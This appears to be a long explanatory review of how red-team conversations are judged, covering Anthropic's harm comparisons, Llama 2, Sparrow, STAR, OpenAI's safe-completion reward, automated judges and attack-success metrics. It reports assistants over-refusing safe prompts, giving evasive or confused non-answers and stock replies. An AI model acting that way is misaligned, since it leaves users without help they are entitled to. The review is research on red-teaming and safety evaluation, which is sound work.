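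Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations from the released red-team comparisons to develop categories, then sorted the preferred replies in a random tenth of the data, about 4,200 replies. They counted 11.8% as acceptable because the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In another 44.5%, the assistant failed to answer and instead wrote nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information or said it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

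These categories don't exactly match the distinction between evasive and explained refusals. A bare refusal on safety grounds could count as acceptable, while "I don't understand the question" counts as a failure whether the assistant was dodging the request or was confused. So although the audit shows that good refusals were rare, it can't show how many of the preferred replies were evasive refusals.

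The researchers did the sorting themselves, and only one person judged each conversation. When they labeled 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa was 0.50, so they often disagreed about individual replies. The totals hardly moved, with 184 failures in one round and 183 in the other, and 54 acceptable replies against 60. (The published counts for the second round add up to 413, so at least one of them must be slightly off.)

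The audit also leaves out the replies that attackers marked as worse, which makes it hard to tell whether attackers passed over good refusals or seldom saw any. A rough calculation suggests that they seldom saw any. Assume that the two replies in a pair are independent, and that attackers always marked the harmful one when only one was harmful. The preferred reply is then harmful only when both are. If h is the share of all replies that were harmful,

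h² = 0.437, so h ≈ 0.66

About a third of the assistant's replies were therefore harmless. If attackers had no preference between acceptable replies and failures, about 7% of the assistant's replies were acceptable. A judge who picked an acceptable reply whenever one was available would have picked one in about 14% of pairs (1 − (1 − 0.07)²). The actual figure was 11.8%. Even if attackers had always preferred failures to acceptable replies, such a judge would have reached only about 16%.

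Two replies to the same message are probably similar, which would give a different judge even fewer chances to choose a good refusal over a failure. Attackers' mistakes would give that judge more chances. The few pairs that did offer this choice could also matter more than their number suggests, because only they can teach a preference model to score a good refusal above a failure. But on these assumptions, a different judge could not have filled the dataset with good refusals, because the assistant hardly ever wrote one.

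The audit also briefly covers BeaverTails, a dataset in which annotators judged replies to prompts from Anthropic's red-team data. They checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and ranked the replies separately for harmfulness and helpfulness. Of the replies they preferred, 45% were harmful, almost the same share as in Anthropic's data. A classifier that Chehbouni and colleagues had trained on their own labels put 19% of the harmless preferred replies in the failure category, compared with 79% in the main audit. The difference could come from the annotators, the separate rankings or better replies to choose from.

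### What did small models learn from the comparisons?

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, on the data. They chose old models because newer ones might already have had safety training, which would make it hard to tell what caused a refusal. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness comparisons and another on the full dataset, including the attackers' choices.

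The researchers then used XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about how to terminate a contract. Each model answered every prompt 25 times.

| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full data |
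|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

Adding the red-team comparisons caused the models to refuse more. All three refused unsafe prompts much more often than safe ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart to some extent. But they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts, which is a high rate.

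Many of these refusals don't read like safety decisions. When a user asked about terminating a contract, the Pythia model with the full training apologized, said it didn't understand and asked the user to rephrase. GPT-2 Large used the word "sorry" in 20% of its replies after training on the full data, and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry," so they counted confused replies along with cautious ones. They also cut replies off at 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which leaves little room for an explanation.

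The training method may have made this worse. The researchers first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies. They then used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favor the preferred reply in each pair without a separate preference model. Red-team comparisons made up about 26% of the full dataset, so if the audit's sample is typical, roughly 12% of the replies the models imitated failed to answer. In Anthropic's version of RLHF, the assistant didn't imitate the preferred replies.

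Small models may also exaggerate the labels' effect on evasiveness. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their smaller models' scores on many standard tests and raised their larger models' scores. Their smallest preference models were the least robust to changes in the mix of helpfulness and red-team data. A 52-billion-parameter assistant might have learned to refuse more selectively from the same comparisons.

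Some of the over-refusal had more to do with the topics attackers chose than with how they judged the conversations, and an outside judge would have been labeling the same topics. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-team conversations, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness conversations. After training on the full data, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but 20% of those that mentioned older people. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, about 4% of the data, GPT-2 Large's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23%. OPT's fell from 26% to 21%, while Pythia's rose by about one point.

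The experiment shows that the red-team comparisons can produce over-refusal, but not that the attackers' judgments were responsible, because no model was trained on anyone else's judgments of the same replies.

### What happened when Anthropic changed the instruction?

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai and colleagues wrote that their earlier assistant was evasive ultimately because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies. They said it refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable message, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

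Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers point to their own instructions, though this passage sounds like criticism of the workers. They had told workers to judge only harm, and an evasive reply is harmless. In a footnote, they add that asking workers to choose the more harmful reply may also have contributed. Asking for the more harmful of two replies gives the same label as asking for the less harmful one, but it takes the conversation in a worse direction.

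The new instruction, to prefer the more thoughtful of two similarly harmless replies, applied only to tests that compared finished models. The red-team comparisons used for training predated it. The experiment therefore shows how the instruction changed people's judgments of evasive models, but not what a model would learn from those judgments.

The tests produced Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess. Only the difference between two scores matters, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons. In the April paper, the assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness had a much higher harmlessness score than the one trained only to be helpful. The gap was much smaller under the new instruction. The researchers published the scores as charts and didn't give a figure for the change.

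An instruction like this could reverse the ranking of two assistants without any change in their behavior. Suppose that an evasive assistant never says anything harmful, and that a merely helpful one gives harmless, thoughtful replies to 60% of attacks and harmful replies to the rest. If workers judge only harm and split ties evenly, the evasive assistant wins 70% of the comparisons and leads by about 147 points. If ties go to the more thoughtful reply, it wins only 40% and trails by about 70 points.

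Late in training, the harmlessness score of Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant went down. The researchers suspect that the assistant was becoming more evasive and losing comparisons in which both responses were equally harmless. Predictions from a model they had trained to predict attackers' success ratings support this. According to those predictions, the assistant became steadily less harmful over the same training, so it was probably losing comparisons for some reason other than harm.

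The workers in these tests still wrote the messages and chose between the replies, as the original attackers had, but they answered a different question, and evasive replies lost much of their advantage. This is the best available evidence that attackers can mark down evasiveness if someone tells them to. However, Anthropic had also switched from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to workers from Surge AI, a data-labeling company, and had improved its underlying models, so the new question may not explain the whole change.

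The researchers' new assistants were "virtually never evasive." The researchers had replaced the human harm labels with a language model's choices, guided by 16 written principles, but they had also added an earlier stage in which the model criticized and rewrote its own harmful replies. The rewritten versions rarely avoided the subject. When the language model later compared pairs of replies, it could choose refusals that gave reasons, an option the attackers seldom had. The improvement therefore can't be credited to replacing the human labels alone.

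The new assistants, trained with a machine judge, also gave stock replies when trained too much. They added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to attacks. This resembled the earlier assistants' habit of recommending therapy, but involved no attacker's harm label. Rewriting some of the judge's principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated replies seemed to help, although the researchers assessed this only by reading samples.

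### Can attackers pick the safest reply?

If the question was the problem, Anthropic could have asked attackers to pick the best reply from the start. It tried something close to this in the early trials, when it asked them to pick the least harmful reply. This confused some attackers and led to errors. Bai and colleagues don't report how many errors attackers made, or whether an assistant trained on these choices was any less evasive.

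For example, a worker might spend three messages leading the assistant toward a burglary plan, finally get a useful tip, and then have to reject it and continue from the refusal. The researchers proposed clearer instructions that would point out this conflict and help workers deal with it, but they did not propose having someone else do the judging.

Meta later used a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on its openly released chat models, the same annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw out unsafe replies and then chose the safest reply under written guidelines. The paper doesn't mention annotators being confused or say which reply a longer conversation continued from. If annotators didn't have to give up a successful attack, they would have had less reason to be confused.

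Meta's guidelines also described a good reply as one that deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks of the request and then offers further information if possible. By that standard, "I can't answer that" is a safe but poor reply.

Meta's pairs also differed from Anthropic's. In Meta's safety data, both replies were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred reply was safe in 18%. Meta dropped pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. If two-thirds of the replies in Anthropic's data were harmful, as estimated above, only about 11% of its pairs would have contained two harmless replies. Meta's annotators probably had far more chances to choose between a good refusal and a poor one.

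The published examples suggest that this worked, at least for the style of refusals. An early version of the model wrote a scam email when asked. After safety training with RLHF, it declined, explained that such emails are unethical and may be illegal, and offered to help in other ways. Meta reports that the model had already learned to explain itself from a few thousand replies that annotators wrote, so the change didn't come from the comparisons alone.

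Over-refusal was a separate problem, and explaining refusals didn't solve it. The model refused legitimate requests more often as Meta increased the safety data from none to about 100,000 examples, while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of prompts in the helpfulness test sets. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts designed to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a candy.

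The low figure is weak evidence about everyday use, because ordinary helpfulness prompts rarely sound dangerous. The LessWrong post *llama we doing this again* called such a low rate absurd, and a commenter replied that it might be true of that dataset but not "in the wild."

Some of the over-refusal may have come from the replies that annotators wrote. The paper presents one as an example of a good answer. A user asks for a brutal roast of themselves, with swearing, and the annotator declines on the grounds that hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable. The annotator explains the refusal and suggests an alternative, but still turns down a joke that the user asked for at their own expense.

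*Llama 2* isn't an independent test of Meta's labels, because Meta trained its safety reward model (its name for a preference model) on Anthropic's red-team comparisons as well as its own. Anthropic's attackers may therefore have influenced Llama 2's refusals too. Another of Meta's training methods, which used no comparisons, could also cause over-refusal. Meta generated safer replies by telling the model to be responsible, then trained the model to give those replies without the instruction. False refusals went up when Meta applied this method to ordinary helpful prompts, so it limited the method to adversarial ones.

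Meta also found that harm judgments were not enough to tell safe replies apart. It helped to make helpfulness comparisons 10% of the safety reward model's data, especially when both replies were safe. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that a reward model trained only on red-teaming questions, with no helpfulness data, often rated helpful replies as harmful. Bai and colleagues had seen much the same with preference models trained only on red-team comparisons. A better judge wouldn't fix this if the judge still rated only harm.

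### How do newer training methods reward explanation?

OpenAI's more recent work changes the reward directly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the company's earlier approach as teaching a model to either comply or refuse, depending on the intent behind the request. This produced blunt refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The newer approach gives each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

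reward = h × s

A reply that clearly breaks the safety policy gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal can be perfectly safe, but if its helpfulness score is only 0.1, its reward is 0.1. A refusal that gives reasons and suggests a good, safer alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and get a reward of 0.6. A reply can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or, like this refusal, by serving the user's wider interests.

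This gives the assistant a reason to explain itself, which Anthropic's harm comparisons did not. OpenAI also changed its policy to allow partial answers. For example, someone who asks about car thieves' most effective methods can get a broad overview of well-known techniques, but not detailed instructions. If the person clearly states that they intend to do harm, the assistant should politely decline to give even the overview.

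The researchers trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On malicious requests, the new method made safe replies more helpful by more than one point on a four-point scale, while safety stayed about the same. On ambiguous requests, it improved safety and slightly improved helpfulness.

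That scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so it partly measures what the new method rewards. A comparison by human judges is more convincing. For each prompt, three to five people compared the two versions' replies without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which version wrote which. They found the new version's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the older version's 30%. They rated 90% of the new version's replies as safe, and 87% of the older version's.

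The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the researchers also gave the new version different initial training examples, which taught it to choose between a full answer, a limited answer, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives. But the older version gave blunt refusals even though Yuan and colleagues don't describe either version as learning from attackers' judgments of their own conversations.

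Other developers have moved in a similar direction. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in February 2025, reports a preference for replies that follow policy and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method works while the model is writing and aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

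### Judge, question or training?

The projects can be compared by who judged the replies and what made one reply better than another.

| Project | Who judged | What made a reply better | How the model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Attackers | Less harm | Often evasively |
| *Llama 2* | Attackers | Safety, under guidelines that asked for an explanation | With explanations, but sometimes refused harmless requests |
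| OpenAI's older method, in Yuan and colleagues | Automated graders | Correctly refusing or complying | Often bluntly |
| OpenAI's newer method, in Yuan and colleagues | Automated graders | Safety and helpfulness together | With explanations and alternatives |

Some models trained on data from attackers refused evasively, while others explained their refusals. The same was true of models trained on data from automated graders. With both kinds of data, explained refusals appeared when the instructions or the reward covered more than safety. The projects also differed in other ways, including how capable the models were, so this pattern doesn't prove that the instructions or reward made the difference. But it fits Anthropic's comparison tests, where the evasive assistant lost much of its lead after workers received a new instruction, even though they were still judging replies to their own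 messages.

Training seems to have affected how often the models were evasive. Anthropic's early assistants became less evasive when the researchers used more helpfulness prompts, without any change to the attackers' labels, and Llama 2 refused more harmless requests as Meta added safety data. Training can also make a poor labeling question more damaging, because an assistant trained strongly to be harmless will learn the easiest reply that counts as harmless. More helpfulness data can reduce refusals, but the assistant still needs an incentive to explain the ones that remain.

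The evidence against using attackers as judges is the weakest. Knowing their own bad intent could have made them harsher on helpful answers, and some may have rated a refusal as worse because they wanted to continue the conversation from it, but no one has shown that either happened often enough to make a model evasive. The clearest problem with using attackers is the confusion in Anthropic's early trials, which came from asking them a question that conflicted with their goal. There is no evidence that this confusion made a model evasive.

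## What is gained and lost when someone else judges the attack?

People who judge someone else's attack have put no work into it and take no pride in its success. But they usually don't know what the attacker was planning, they cost money, and they have to read whatever the attacker got the model to say. Some developers have kept the attacker's verdict and added a check or a clearer rule, while others have relied on separate reviewers or on software.

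### Attackers who label first and others who check

Facebook researchers had attackers label their own conversations in 2020, before Anthropic did. To build the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, Xu and colleagues asked workers to chat with a bot for 14 turns and try to provoke unsafe replies. The workers labeled every reply as they went, and three other people later checked the labels.

To tag an unsafe reply, attackers had to estimate how much of the population would find it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half or more than half. This makes attackers think about other people's reactions instead of their own plan, which may make the labels more consistent. But the estimate still comes from someone who was hoping for an unsafe reply.

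Xu and colleagues chose test examples on which several of the checkers agreed. They acknowledge that this can miss replies that offend mainly a minority group.

They also warned against ranking the chatbots by the tags from the original attacks, because workers' skill and experience varied during the collection. Instead, they cut 180 recorded conversations short, had each chatbot write the next reply, and asked workers to judge it. Workers judged 55% of the basic chatbot's replies acceptable, compared with 96.6% of the safest version's. Because every chatbot continued the same conversations, none could look safe just because its attackers were weak. However, this method doesn't test how a chatbot responds when an attacker adapts to its replies.

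### One written rule for each attack

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Each attacker received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then rated whether Sparrow had done so, on a scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow." This is still self-labeling, but everyone who received the same rule had the same written standard.

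DeepMind also made choosing between replies a separate task from attacking Sparrow. In that task, a model wrote both sides of the conversation and workers picked the best continuation, so nobody had a reason to mark a good refusal as harmful just to continue an attack from it. But many of these workers had never attacked Sparrow or rated conversations against its rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that some of them unknowingly preferred replies that broke a rule.

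In one experiment, the researchers collected 1,078 adversarial conversations and had other people rate them against all the rules. Two people judged each rule in each conversation, and nobody judged more than five rules per conversation. When these raters judged whether the chatbot had said anything harmful in general, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.37. It rose to 0.53 when they judged the specific rules and the researchers combined the answers into whether any rule had been broken. The 95% confidence intervals (0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.59) don't overlap.

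This is good evidence that a written standard makes reviewers more consistent, because both figures come from the same conversations. Comparisons between projects are less useful. For example, Anthropic's reviewers reached a kappa of 0.55 with no definition of harm, perhaps because their conversations were easier to judge.

Written rules also leave gaps. Some attackers in the experiment were told to look for harm in general, and about 3% of their conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. All of these harms involved misinformation or dangerous information. A developer who asks only whether the model broke fixed rules could miss such failures, even if the attacker noticed them.

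### Separate reviewers and an arbitrator

Google separated the two jobs more fully for its LaMDA chatbot. *LaMDA* (2022) describes one task for holding conversations and another for labeling their safety, with three workers judging each reply. Ten test participants had earlier labeled 25 conversations each, which gave Google a reference set for checking later workers. Anthropic couldn't easily check its attackers this way because each created different material.

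*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system that Google DeepMind used in January 2024. In this system, 225 people attacked a proprietary language model in 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns. Software generated the instructions for each attack, including which rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. For attacks involving hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target. The attackers chose the topic.

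A reviewer can learn part of the attacker's purpose from these instructions. For example, if the rule forbids helping with crime and the attacker asks about empty houses, a reviewer who knows the rule can read the answer with crime in mind instead of assuming that the user is going on vacation. But the reviewer still doesn't know how the attacker meant to combine this answer with the next one.

After the conversation, the attacker judged whether the model had broken the assigned rule or any other. Two reviewers then rated the assigned rule on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke" to "definitely didn't break," and explained why. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then added a third rating with an explanation. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings.

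If one reviewer chooses "probably broke" and the other "probably didn't break," they disagree about the basic question, but their ratings are only one step apart. That is below the two-step threshold, so no arbitrator reviews the case. This saves effort when neither reviewer is sure, but these may also be the cases where a third opinion would help most.

An arbitrator can side with a reviewer who noticed something the other missed. In one case, a reviewer objected that a chatbot's list of controversial women contained only conservatives. The arbitrator understood the objection but mostly agreed with the other reviewer, thinking the choice was a coincidence. According to Weidinger and colleagues, arbitrators usually weighed both arguments.

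But an arbitrator who has read two explanations doesn't judge independently, and a persuasive explanation can be wrong. The researchers read the arbitrators' reasoning to assess it, but didn't test whether arbitration made the verdicts more accurate.

The written reasons also show why people disagreed. Some reviewers thought that a story containing harmful stereotypes promoted them, while others thought it only described them. Reviewers also disagreed about whether a disclaimer made a reply acceptable and who was to blame when an attacker had tricked the model. A developer can settle some of these questions by rewriting the rule. Anthropic's 0-to-4 ratings showed that people disagreed, but not whether they had noticed different things or were answering different questions.

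Even with rules, explanations and matched reviewers, agreement in STAR was similar to that in the earlier projects. Alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no answers.

### How the way of settling disputes changes the result

The projects differed in what judges knew and in what happened when they disagreed.

| Project | Who judged | What they had to go on | What happened when judges disagreed |
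|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team data | The attacker | Their own plan and the replies, with no definition of harm | Most conversations had only one judge |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (Xu and colleagues) | The attacker, then three checkers | An estimate of how many people would object | Test examples needed agreement among checkers |
| Sparrow experiment (Glaese and colleagues) | Two outside raters for each rule | The conversation and written rules | For training a classifier, one rater was enough to count a violation |
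| STAR (Weidinger and colleagues) | The attacker, then two reviewers | The conversation and the assigned rule | An arbitrator judged the larger disagreements |

The choice of method can greatly change the reported failure rate. Suppose two reviewers each find a rule break in 40% of conversations, and their kappa is 0.5, close to the agreement in STAR. A developer who counts only the conversations where both reviewers found a rule break would report a failure rate of 28%, while one who counts every conversation where at least one did would report 52% from the same reviews.

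Whether to require agreement among labelers depends on the purpose. Requiring it removes many doubtful labels from a test set. But when the goal is to find dangerous replies, a single well-founded objection may be the most valuable result, and a majority vote would discard it.

### Does it matter who the reviewers are?

Weidinger and colleagues usually assigned attacks on a demographic group to reviewers from that group, reasoning that they know the relevant stereotypes best and have the strongest claim to judge them. For comparison, the researchers had reviewers from outside the group judge some of the conversations. Reviewers from the targeted group found rule breaks in 45% of conversations, while outside reviewers found them in 38%.

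The size of the gap is uncertain because the published figures conflict. The 38% comes from the appendix, but the main text gives 39% and 30% for what seems to be the same quantity. None of these fits the appendix's separate figures for outsiders, 40% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes. If the combined figure covers only those two rules, it should be between 40% and 41%, which would reduce the gap to four or five points.

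Most of the gap between reviewers from the targeted group and outsiders came from hate speech, where reviewers from the targeted group found rule violations in 50% of conversations. For stereotypes, their rate was 44%, and the difference from outsiders could easily be due to chance. The two groups also mostly read different conversations, so it would be fairer to compare their results on only the 17% that both groups reviewed.

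The explanations suggest that outsiders objected to different things and weren't simply more lenient. Reviewers from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudice, but they gave the model more credit for refusals and disclaimers.

Replacing the attacker with an outside judge doesn't make the verdict neutral, because the verdict also depends on who the outsider is. Anthropic didn't match its attackers or reviewers to the groups targeted in the conversations, and an attacker who provoked an insult about another group may have been poorly placed to judge how bad it was.

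### How often did reviewers overrule attackers?

None of these papers appears to report how often outside judges rejected the attackers' own verdicts. STAR's data would be especially useful for measuring this, because every attack had a first verdict followed by at least two reviews, and at least 198 of the 313 participants worked as both attackers and reviewers, though never on the same conversation. In Anthropic's review experiment, by contrast, the reviewers and most of the attackers came from different platforms, which made the effect of authorship hard to isolate.

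Weidinger and colleagues tested whether attackers succeeded more often when targeting their own group and found no significant difference. Attackers from the targeted group broke the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, and other attackers did so in 29%. When the researchers counted any broken rule, the figures were 41% and 35%.

The researchers don't say whose verdicts these are. Reviewers rated only whether the assigned rule was broken, so the figures for breaking any rule may come from the attackers. If the figures for the assigned rule also come from the attackers, they claimed fewer successes than the reviewers found, which would count against the idea that attackers exaggerate. But a stricter way of combining the reviewers' ratings could also explain the lower figures.

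Public red-teaming contests could provide another test. Contestants compete for recognition or prizes, so they have a stronger reason to exaggerate than Anthropic's attackers, whose pay didn't depend on their ratings. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, members of the public attacked eight models from leading AI developers. Weidinger and colleagues used some of those conversations to compare the topics people chose, but they don't report how many claimed successes the judges accepted.

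Large contests may produce too many conversations for people to judge. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an organizer describes a competition with more than two million chats and says it wasn't feasible to hire people to read them all. Organizers could still have people judge a random sample of the claimed successes. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share that human judges would confirm.

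### The cost in time and distress

In STAR, outside judging took about as long as attacking. Participants spent 1,614 hours on attacks and 1,622 hours on reviews and arbitration, or about 12 minutes on each per conversation. At that rate, judging Anthropic's 38,961 attacks would have taken about 7,600 hours and cost around $150,000 at $20 an hour, though the real cost would have been much lower because Anthropic's conversations were shorter. Self-labeling took only a few extra clicks, because the attacker had already read the conversation.

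Reviewing may also be more upsetting than attacking. DeepMind asked Sparrow's workers whether exposure to harmful language had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without it. They reported a worse effect in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) after attacking and in 13 of 209 (6.2%) after rating other people's conversations. Both rates are low, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

A likely reason for the difference is that attackers knew the rule before they started and could skip it. Raters had to read at least part of a conversation before deciding whether to skip it, so they could still see something distressing. Two raters mentioned skipping a sexual conversation, and another found one about suicide difficult.

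### Handing the judgment to a machine

Software can judge any number of conversations without exposing anyone to them. This helps explain why the red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used automated judges far more often than human ones.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use red-teaming datasets. Most considered human judgment more trustworthy than automated judges, but only eight used any human judgment in their evaluations. One complained that an automated judge could give different scores for the same prompt, and another said that researchers don't examine the judges closely enough before using them. Most interviewees were PhD students, so practices at large developers may differ.

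The practitioners' human checks were often informal too. Most practitioners had no particular criteria for choosing annotators. One hired people on Mechanical Turk to check an automatic classifier, but worried that anonymous workers might rush to earn more, as some of Anthropic's attackers seem to have done.

Wan and colleagues compared eight automated judges with one person's labels. The highest kappa was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.21, for a content filter called OpenAI Moderation.

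OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 replies that the person had labeled as successful attacks, and flagged 45 that the person had not. Of those 45, 34 came from a Llama-3 model, and 32 of the 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The filter scores only the reply, not the request, and may flag a reply for containing the word "bomb" even when the model is declining to help build one.

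This kind of error could discourage a model from explaining its refusals. A refusal that explains why someone shouldn't build a bomb has to mention the bomb, while "I can't answer that" contains nothing alarming. A developer who used such a filter as a reward could teach a model to be evasive without using any attacker's labels.

The filter and the person mostly flagged different replies. Of the 58 replies the filter flagged, the person had also flagged only 13. The overall results obscure this disagreement. The attack success rate was similar whether judged by the filter (5.6%) or the person (4.6%), and the two agreed on 92% of the replies because neither flagged most of them.

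Other judges made different mistakes. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed only three of the 48 successes but counted 20 attacks as successful that the person had rejected. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark added only six but missed 21. Using software instead of attackers as judges removes the influence of effort and pride, but the software still applies a definition of harm that the researchers using it may never have examined.

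The definition of harm used to judge an attack sometimes comes from earlier attackers. One practitioner judged replies with a classifier built from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data and said that the study had inherited that dataset's definition of toxicity. Labels that attackers gave in 2020 therefore helped define what counted as a successful attack in another team's research.

The four language-model judges that Wan and colleagues tested all used GPT-4o, which is far behind today's best models, so newer judges may make fewer mistakes. But some problems don't depend on the judge's ability. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of the 35 successes it missed. The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge gave ratings from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when Wan and colleagues counted a 3 or higher as success, and 1.3% when they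 counted only a 5.

The human labels have limits too. The annotator could tell whether a piece of code would work but couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history was false, which an attacker who had made up the claim would have known.

### When can success rates be compared?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that two success rates are comparable if both accurately measure the same thing. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these two conditions.

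One study compared two attack methods using success rates that measured different things. It counted one method as successful on a request if any of 392 replies was harmful, but judged the other on a single reply per request. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

Anthropic's attackers saw two replies at every turn, so a four-turn conversation gave them eight chances to get a harmful one. If each reply had a 10% chance of being harmful, they would see at least one harmful reply in about 57% of conversations. A test that collects one reply to each message would find a 10% failure rate for the same model. Comparing results from the two kinds of test therefore wouldn't show which of two models was safer, regardless of who judged the replies.

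Accuracy is a problem even when the rates are meant to measure the same thing. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes. The success rate that the judge reports will on average be

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, but recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the second. The first system looks less safe only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on it.

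In Wan and colleagues' results, the HarmBench classifier classified 4.4% of attacks on a Llama-2 model and 1.9% of attacks on a Llama-3 model as successful, while the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. Based on the published counts, the classifier must have recognized about 77% of the successful attacks on Llama-2 but only 38% of those on Llama-3. Most of those it missed on Llama-3 were misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation made the opposite error and rated Llama-3 as much easier to attack, so the choice of judge could have determined which model looked safer.

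A judge's errors distort comparisons between systems less when the error rates are the same for all of them. If a judge recognized 90% of successful attacks on every system and wrongly flagged 30% of failed ones, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two systems' attack success rates would shrink to 12, but their ranking would stay the same.

The formula also applies to human judges. Attackers who know their own plans may recognize more of the real successes than reviewers do, but they may also count more failures as successes. Neither tendency would change Anthropic's ranking of its models if it affected every model equally. But if attackers judged more generously after repeated refusals, the ranking would change, because some models refused more often.

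Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each system under test. Wan and colleagues suggest checking automated judges against a small set of human labels and repeating comparisons with more than one judge. Both would require people to read some conversations, but far fewer than all of them.

### Anthropic's attacks as a benchmark

Anthropic's red-team attacks now also serve as a test for models built after people wrote the attacks. *Anthropic Red Team*, a page from the Stanford lab AIMS, reports that the HELM Safety leaderboard uses 995 fixed items from the red-team conversations and has results for 81 models. An automated judge scores whether each model avoids complying.

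This removes several of the original problems. All the models are given the same messages and scored by the same judge, and an attacker's effort or mood can't affect the result. The attackers' own ratings don't affect the scores, and no one has to write or label anything to test a new model.

But the attackers wrote their messages in response to Anthropic's models of 2021 and 2022. A person attacking a current model would change approach depending on how it answered, while the benchmark's messages are fixed. AIMS lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish between the best models. High scores show that models now resist these particular messages, but are much weaker evidence of how they would handle an attacker who adapts.

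The benchmark could also have the same weakness as the original harm comparisons. If the judge checks only for compliance, "I can't answer that" should score as well as a refusal that explains the danger and offers help.

Some of the items may not deserve a refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a different set of prompts, which its creators had designed to violate AI companies' policies. They judged only one of the ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline, and two clearly allowed. Some of Anthropic's attackers only tried to get the assistant to talk about farts or alphabet soup. Someone would have to read the benchmark's items to find out whether it includes attacks like these. If it does, a model could lose points for a harmless answer.
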